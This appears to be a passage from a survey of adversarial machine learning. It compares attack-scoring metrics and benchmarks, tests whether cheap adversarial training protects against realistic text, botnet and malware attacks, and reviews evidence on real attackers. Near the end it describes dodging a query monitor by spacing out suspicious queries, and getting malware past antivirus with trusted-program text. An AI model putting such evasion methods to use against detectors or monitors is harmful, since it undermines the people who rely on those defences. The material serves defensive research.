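In the first two rows, the same 40-point difference gives more than twice the score against the worse model. This is odd, because Fenaux and Kerschbaum introduced the score to stop attacks from getting credit for choosing poor models. They consider it fairer than the plain difference s − b, but that difference would treat these two attacks alike. In the last two rows, both attacks are perfect, but the score ranks one above the other. I prefer the last column, which has a direct meaning and gives every perfect attack 100%.

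Squaring also exaggerates differences between attacks on the same model. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 15.1% of images with no attack, 21.3% under SSAH and 47.0% under an attack called A³. A³ therefore added about five times as many errors as SSAH, but its score of 0.198 is nearly nine times SSAH's 0.023.

A bigger limitation is that the formula doesn't account for the norm, the size of the limit or the number of queries, so BIA's 0.81 and ATA's 0.52 are no easier to compare than their success rates. ATA's score also covers only two of its three targets, because the error rate on unaltered images was missing for the third.

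The same problem affects one of Fenaux and Kerschbaum's main conclusions, that transfer attacks may be easier than people thought. On defended CIFAR-10 models, a transfer attack called AEG had an average success rate of 42.5% (the paper prints 47.5%, apparently by mistake), while the white-box attack A³ averaged 42.1%. This would be a hardness inversion if both attacks had faced the same models with the same permitted set, but their target models differed. Four of AEG's five targets used another kind of adversarial training. On the fifth, trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, AEG succeeded only 21.6% of the time.

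### 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

A fairer comparison runs every attack on the same models. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, did this on a large scale by taking well-known white-box attacks apart and recombining the pieces. Every attack in their scheme makes six choices:

| Part of the attack | Options |
| --- | --- |
| The loss it tries to change | 4 |
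| A saliency map, which weights features by their likely usefulness | 3 |
| The norm that shapes each step | 3 |
| Whether to begin at a random point near the original | 2 |
| Whether to rewrite the variables so that every value stays legal | 2 |
| The optimiser, which turns gradients into steps | 4 |

Combining the options gives 576 attacks, eight of which were already known. "None" counts as an option for the loss and for the saliency map.

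Sheatsley and colleagues charge each attack for time as well as distance:

B = ‖δ‖ + θT

where T is the computing time and θ, which they vary from 0 to 2, is the weight given to it. Suppose one attack needs a distance of 0.2 and a time of 0.5, and another needs a distance of 0.4 and a time of 0.1. The first is cheaper if θ is below 0.5 and the second if θ is above it. The sum has no natural unit, and a faster computer or better code would change T, so the value of θ has to come from a particular attacker's circumstances.

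"The Space of Adversarial Strategies" plots the model's accuracy under each attack against the attack's budget. It also plots the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reaches at each budget, and calls this curve the Pareto Ensemble Attack. It ranks attacks by the area between their own curve and this one, with a smaller area being better.

The range of budgets affects the area between an attack's curve and the best-of-all curve, and so can change the ranking. Suppose attack A fools the model on 60% of inputs once the budget reaches 0.2 and never fools it on the rest, while attack B needs a budget of 0.5 but then always succeeds. The best-of-all curve follows A up to 0.5 and B after that. Over budgets from 0 to 1, A's area is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so B ranks first because its area is smaller. If the range stops at 0.8, A's area falls to 0.12 while B's stays at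 0.18, so A ranks first.

None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. To reduce accuracy below 1% on MNIST, the best new combination needed 41% less distance than the best known attack under L0, 50% less under L2 and 8% less under L∞. These comparisons slightly favour the new attacks, because the best of 192 candidates for each norm was chosen after the results were known.

That measure also ranks some good attacks too low. Two known L2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, removed most of the model's accuracy while moving inputs almost no distance, but they never got it below 1%, so they count as needing an infinite budget and rank 136th and 137th of 192. Sheatsley and colleagues use the area because it reflects the whole curve.

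They then used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether a ranking from one setting holds in another. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What changed | Did the ranking hold? |
| --- | --- |
| The norm that measures distance | Poorly, especially between L0 and L∞ |
| The weight on time | Well under L∞; less well under L2 as the weights moved apart; poorly under L0 between no weight and some |
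| The data set | Well under L0 except on CIFAR-10, whose ranking matched no other data set under any norm |
| Ordinary or adversarially trained model | Often poorly, especially on images |

Under L∞, attack rankings were most consistent between similar kinds of data. The rankings on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing were almost identical, as were those on two collections of network traffic.

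Adversarial training could change the ranking of attacks drastically. With an L2 limit and no penalty for time, the ten best attacks on the ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Anyone who chose attacks by their results on undefended models would have picked some of the worst ones for testing the defence.

The norm that an attack's steps suit is a poor guide to which limit the attack handles best. In half of the 42 relevant comparisons, attacks whose steps suited an L∞ limit did better under an L2 limit than attacks whose steps suited L2.

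This study covers only untargeted white-box attacks and ignores domain constraints. Four of its seven data sets describe network traffic, phishing sites or malware, where many crafted records may be impossible. Enforcing the constraints could change those rankings again, as it did for the attacks on the botnet detector TabNet.

### Benchmarks with equal budgets

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and stopped each one after 2,000 passes through the model per image. The limit counts both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Unlike running time, the number of passes doesn't depend on hardware. It is also a fairer measure than the number of steps, because some attacks use two passes per step while others restart several times or tune their own settings.

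Like Sheatsley and colleagues, they compare each attack with a best-of-all curve, but they build theirs from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. This standard is stricter. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the lowest accuracy either one reaches alone is 50%, but using the better attack for each image reduces accuracy to zero.

An attack's optimality score is

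(ρε₀ − area under its curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best-of-all curve)

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best-of-all curve reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. A score of 1 means that the attack matches the best-of-all curve over this range.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of attacks A and B from the earlier example. If the model is right on every unaltered input, ε₀ is 0.5 and the areas under A's curve and the best-of-all curve are both 0.32. A therefore scores 1, although it never succeeds on 40% of the inputs, and B scores 0, although it eventually succeeds on all of them. The area used by Sheatsley and colleagues put B ahead over the full range of budgets. Cinà and colleagues also report each attack's success rate with no limit on distance, which would be 60% for A and 100% for B.

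Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. APGD, an improved form of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under L1 in its designers' code and 26% in a popular software library. The library restarts the attack five times by default instead of once, so it used up its allowed passes before trying smaller changes. On ImageNet under L2, the designers' version scored 36.2% and another library's version 95.9%, probably because they used different losses. These scores apply to the attacks' default settings, and adjusting the settings to the cap on passes might change the ranking.

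No single attack matched the best-of-all curve everywhere, so Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttackBench, split one total budget among several attacks. Their method repeatedly adds the run that brings the largest improvement per pass. They chose the mixtures on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. They compared the mixtures with AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks.

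Scionis and colleagues found that under L∞ with 12,000 passes, the mixture did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models when they compared whole curves, but on only 5 when they compared accuracy at the usual limit. Both results make sense because AutoAttack is designed for a single limit. The comparison of curves may favour the mixture slightly, because they ran AutoAttack at ten limits and joined the results with straight lines, which understate its strength wherever the true curve falls below them.

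The size of the limit also changes the ranking of defences. Varying the L2 limit on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of the 20 defended models by at least five places. The ranking also depends on the norm. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under L∞ ranked 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

These two benchmarks use only white-box gradients, so they may overrate a defence that makes gradients hard to use. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) similarly benchmarked more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For untargeted attacks, they set an L∞ limit of 16/255 and ten steps, and crafted most of the inputs on a ResNet-50 network. The table shows success rates for five attacks that differ in how they use the gradient. The last column averages the twelve other targets, which include five defences.

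| Attack | On ResNet-50 itself | On the other targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (one large step) | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM (ten small steps) | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7% | 31.0% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% |

I-FGSM is far better than FGSM at fooling the substitute model it has access to, but worse at fooling other models. A transfer attack searches for inputs that fool the substitute, and a change fitted closely to the substitute may not work on other models, so this result isn't a hardness inversion. Several newer attacks, including AI-FGTM, do worse than the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers left strong earlier attacks out of their tests.

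Limiting every attack to ten steps still doesn't give them equal compute budgets, because I-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while many newer attacks average the gradients at several nearby points. Suya and colleagues argue for giving each attack the same running time, since a real attacker wants the most successes before a deadline. In their tests, this let some fast attacks run for more steps and succeed more often.

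*TabAttackBench* (2025) describes its distance limits for attacks on tabular data as "standardised", but the limit is 0.3 for PGD and two related attacks and 1 for three others. It sets each attack's limit at the value where success most often stopped rising. This is a reasonable way to show each attack at its best, but it gives some attackers more than three times the distance of others. Attacks on chat models have no natural distance limit, so *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records queries, time and computing operations separately.

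### What a paper needs to report

Others can compare an attack only if the paper states the permitted set exactly, including the norm, the size of the limit and any rules on valid inputs. LGV's 72.4% is almost impossible to interpret because its limit is missing. A paper should also list what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defences. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks they studied used the target's training procedure to build substitutes, often without saying so in the threat model.

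The targets should be public models, identified by version and reported with their error rates on unaltered inputs. At least some should be defended, because attack rankings on ordinary models can carry over badly to defended ones. Of the papers Fenaux and Kerschbaum evaluated, only one had tested its attack on defended ImageNet models and four on defended CIFAR-10 models.

Measuring an attack's effort requires a unit and a total that includes restarts, failed trials and any search for good settings. Results at several budgets are more useful than a result at only one. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025), for example, plots accuracy against the amount of computation. Such results also help to show whether a low success rate comes from a strong defence or from a search that stopped too soon. *RobustBlack* (2024) checked this by giving two black-box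 attacks four times their usual budget against an adversarially trained model. The attacks still succeeded less often than they had with the usual budget against an undefended model.

The most useful results to publish are the smallest successful change to each input, the effort it took and the altered input itself. Anyone could then recompute the success rate under a different limit, check the altered inputs against another norm or a new rule, and combine the attack with others to look for hardness inversions. Publishing the code with its exact settings would also let them run the attack on new models.

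## Whether simplified restrictions predict real attacks

A security team can easily test a model against small changes to its numerical inputs, but real attackers rewrite programs and reword messages. Usually neither set of changes contains the other, so researchers have to measure how well the test results predict resistance to real attacks.

### Hardening models with cheap examples

Adversarial training needs many attacked inputs, and realistic ones are slow to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report that an attack that rewrites Windows malware took 45.3 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds. They tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic attacks. For each of three tasks, they trained one model normally,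 hardened others with equal numbers of either unrealistic or realistic examples, and then subjected all the models to realistic attacks.

- **Text.** The cheap attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words, as in "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic one, TextFooler, swaps in synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". A second synonym attack, PWWS, served only for testing.
- **Botnet traffic.** PGD was the cheap attack. The realistic one, FENCE, changes one field and then adjusts the fields that depend on it.
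- **Windows malware.** The cheap attacks were PGD and two versions of MOEVA, one of which obeyed written rules about the features. The realistic one, AIMED, evolves altered files and runs each in an isolated system to check that it still works.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The malware row uses PGD as the cheap attack.

| Data and realistic attack | Not hardened | Hardened with cheap examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
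| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News, PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
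| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet traffic, helped somewhat for text and did almost nothing for malware. The PWWS rows are the fairest comparison for text, because no model had trained on that attack. In those rows, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. In the malware test, training on examples from either version of MOEVA slightly lowered robust accuracy, including the version whose records all obeyed the written rules. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples did not help with text or malware.

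TextFooler's edits are only loosely "realistic", since Morris and colleagues found that readers often rejected its substitutions. Misspelling is also a realistic tactic for someone posting abuse. The text results are therefore better evidence of how far protection carries from one kind of edit to another than of whether unrealistic examples protect against real attackers.

There are also two reasons for caution about the perfect botnet scores. First, FENCE uses gradients, and MOEVA succeeded every time on another botnet detector where gradient attacks had always failed. Second, Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only botnet records, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also score 100%. They do report how often each detector rates a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. After training on PGD, the figure was 97% for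 Neris but only 64% for Rbot.

### Why the three cases differ

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing where the attacks move an input. They measure whether two attacks move it in the same direction, using cosine similarity, and how far each one goes:

aggressiveness = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x − n‖

where n is the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wants, among those the model classifies correctly. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the input as far as that example.

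| Task | Cosine similarity of cheap and realistic changes | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text (two data sets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Botnet (three data sets) | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that examples that take little compute to generate help if they change the same features as realistic examples, in the same direction and by about the same amount. On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both relied most on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

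This accounts for the failure on malware, but direction and distance don't explain why text did worse than botnet traffic. The two text attacks were closer in distance than the two botnet attacks and about as similar in direction, yet the protection was weaker. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler's examples being more widely spread, so that many of them fall outside the area the misspelled examples cover.

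Differences between the permitted sets may be a simpler explanation. Both botnet attacks had an L2 limit of 12, and FENCE had to obey extra rules, so PGD could make every change that FENCE could. Most synonyms lie outside the set of small spelling changes, and AIMED moved malware roughly 2,000 times as far as PGD did. It is therefore unclear whether PGD's malware examples failed because no program could produce them or because they stayed too close to the originals. Raising PGD's limit did not move its examples further from the originals, and MOEVA ran with a small limit that was already enough to fool the model.

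### Robustness to several kinds of change

If one convenient set of perturbations is too narrow, a defender can train on several, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this can fail even on a very simple task. Each input in that task has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label.

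Suppose each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 for positive inputs and −0.03 for negative ones, with random variation of about 1. One feature alone is nearly useless, but the sum of all of them is typically 300 or −300, give or take 100, so it identifies the label about 99.9% of the time. One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06 (an L∞ limit), and another may make changes that total up to 2 (an L1 limit). These attacks have the following effects on a positive input.

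| What the classifier uses | L∞ attacker | L1 attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strong feature | Lowers it from 1 to 0.94 | Flips it from 1 to −1 |
| The sum of the weak features | Lowers it from 300 to −300 | Lowers it from 300 to 298 |

Using both kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. If the L∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a positive input and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a negative one, both inputs usually have a strong feature of 1 and weak features that average −0.03. The two inputs follow the same distribution but have different correct labels, so any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

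The trade-off between robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to L1 changes is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 was 71.0% accurate against them, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 changes for each image. Training against both raised accuracy against this stronger attacker to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a separate model trained and tested on L1 changes alone.

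Results were worse on MNIST, where a model trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together had about 50% accuracy. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the model learned to ignore any brightness below about 0.3, the L∞ limit. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold. PGD doesn't find this attack because the gradient is zero below the threshold, but attacks that don't use gradients did.

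Real attackers can also combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split its perturbation budget between rotating and shifting a CIFAR-10 image and adding L∞ noise. Accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 65.7% when the attacker had to choose a single type of change. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise made less difference. On a linear classifier, it makes no difference, because the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one.

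A defender may also fail to anticipate a kind of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models and tested them on attacks that included artificial fog, snow and warping. The table shows some of their results for models trained only on L∞ changes. A score of 100 means that a model is as accurate under an attack as models trained against that attack.

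| L∞ limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Average score against six other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a moderate L∞ limit tripled the model's score against attacks it had not been trained on. A larger limit improved the score against L∞ attacks but lowered the average against the others, so anyone who measured only L∞ robustness would have picked the worse defence. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) added eighteen attacks in a later version of the benchmark and found many techniques that improve robustness to unforeseen attacks.

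Newer results suggest that the problem remains. In the benchmark by Scionis and colleagues, the best defence against L∞ attacks ranked far lower under other norms. In tests by Fazlija and colleagues, obvious recolouring fooled a classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks.

### What learning theory guarantees

Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that robust learning is possible for any known permitted set, whatever its shape, if the class of models is simple enough to have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide points on a plane, it is three. With enough training data, the learner's error under attack comes close to that of the best model in the class, though the learner may have to produce something outside the class, such as a majority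 vote among several models from the class.

The theorem does not guarantee that the best model performs well. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the set of permitted changes is well defined when an attacker may use either kind, but the best defence still does no better than guessing.

A defender who doesn't know the permitted set can't learn it from ordinary training data. In the artificial task, unaltered examples don't show whether to expect the L∞ or the L1 attacker, so the defender has no basis for choosing between the strong feature and the weak ones, however many examples are available. The defender has to learn from attacks instead. In a 2021 paper, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro studied how many successful attacks a learner must see before it becomes robust to a set that is unknown but fixed. It is harder to prepare for a set that changes, as it did when spammers moved their text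 into images.

### What real attackers do

The best-known evidence on real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the narrow sense or from the use of gradients. They then obtained data on some 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, phishers had used old tricks, which Eykholt and colleagues list as blurring, cropping and misspelling. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) likewise found that phishers often alter logos, pop-ups and login forms.

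The company's pages are limited evidence because they were selected from those the detector was uncertain about. An attacker with a good search would aim for a page that the detector confidently labels legitimate, and the selection would miss that page. It is also hard to tell a deliberate trick from careless work, since a blurred logo could be either.

A phishing page has to fool its victim as well as the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people a mixture of legitimate and phishing pages. Of four laboratory alterations meant to evade a detector, only added typing errors made the pages easier for people to recognise as phishing. Real phishing pages that had got past a company's detector were also easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. Phishers may therefore lose some victims by evading the detector,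 although these two groups of pages came from different years. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so people in everyday life would probably notice less.

Records of other incidents are sparse. Eykholt and colleagues examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and only one involved criminals. Two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to animate other people's faces, and fed the results to a facial recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. The other three cases were the work of security researchers and involved a face recognition company's exposed server, a spam filter and a malware detector. The spam filter attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned, so the researchers could collect the scores and use them to train a substitute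 model.

These findings concern how attackers search more than what they may submit. A detector that fails against PGD may also fail against someone who guesses repeatedly within the same permitted set. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that a real attacker might replace its gradient attack with random trials. The evidence against norm balls is stronger. A phisher who swaps a logo or crops a page makes a large change in any norm, so robustness to tiny changes is little evidence of robustness to these edits.

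### Whether most systems need robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial examples. They compare what a company loses through attacks with what it loses because a robust model makes more ordinary mistakes. Leaving out the cost of training, their model favours robustness if

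p · cₐ · (A − z) > (1 − p) · cₙ · z

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, cₐ is the cost of an error on an attack and cₙ the cost of any other error. (The simplified equation in the paper omits one z, apparently by mistake.) The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust one errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs.

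Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. If all errors do equal harm, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which few robust models achieve. If an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and if it does a hundred times as much, to 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad.

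The assumption about the robust model is too optimistic. The best robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.3% accurate under attack. If the ordinary model is 99.5% accurate and 1% of inputs are still attacks, the robust model is the better choice when a successful attack does at least about eight times as much harm as an ordinary error. That ratio is plausible for fraud detection but not for sorting holiday photographs.

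Raff and colleagues also point out that companies can often protect themselves more cheaply by restricting who may query a model, retraining it regularly or checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. They say in-person registration would have been a better safeguard than face recognition against the Chinese tax fraud, which brought in $77 million. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other firms' products. Antivirus software is another hard case, because anyone can buy a copy and study it. Researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text from its list of trusted programs.

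Their survey of cases, however, left out incidents that relied only on human effort, although Apruzzese and colleagues found attackers using simple human tricks. They also treat the probability of poisoning as close to zero, although Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker could cheaply buy control of training images.

### Why few attacks are on record

The lack of known attacks may partly reflect weak detection. An input that fools a detector raises no alert, so a company may learn of it only if someone traces the damage back to the model. Monitoring queries helps against careless attackers. In one test by Eykholt and colleagues, a monitor caught PGD in 93 of 100 attempts on an adversarially trained model. When the attacker put 35 rounds of harmless queries between the suspicious ones, the monitor caught 75, and with longer gaps the attack succeeded almost every time. Apruzzese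 and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. A more recent paper on network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeats their finding without adding new cases.

Attackers may also have had no reason to try anything harder. Malware authors, for example, can disguise a program with off-the-shelf packing software, which hides its contents. But Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its standard security, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way in, and they advise companies to plan for this.

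The difficulty of an attack depends partly on the skill it requires, which researchers rarely measure. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on knowledge of phishing that took years to acquire and that most criminals lack.

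Automated attackers can make that knowledge much easier to obtain. GPT-Red beat human competitors in one test, though it had privileged access to its targets, and language models can draft and revise attacks without an expert. The case against robust models depends on the estimate that attacks are rare, but that estimate comes from a period when sophisticated attacks required scarce experts.
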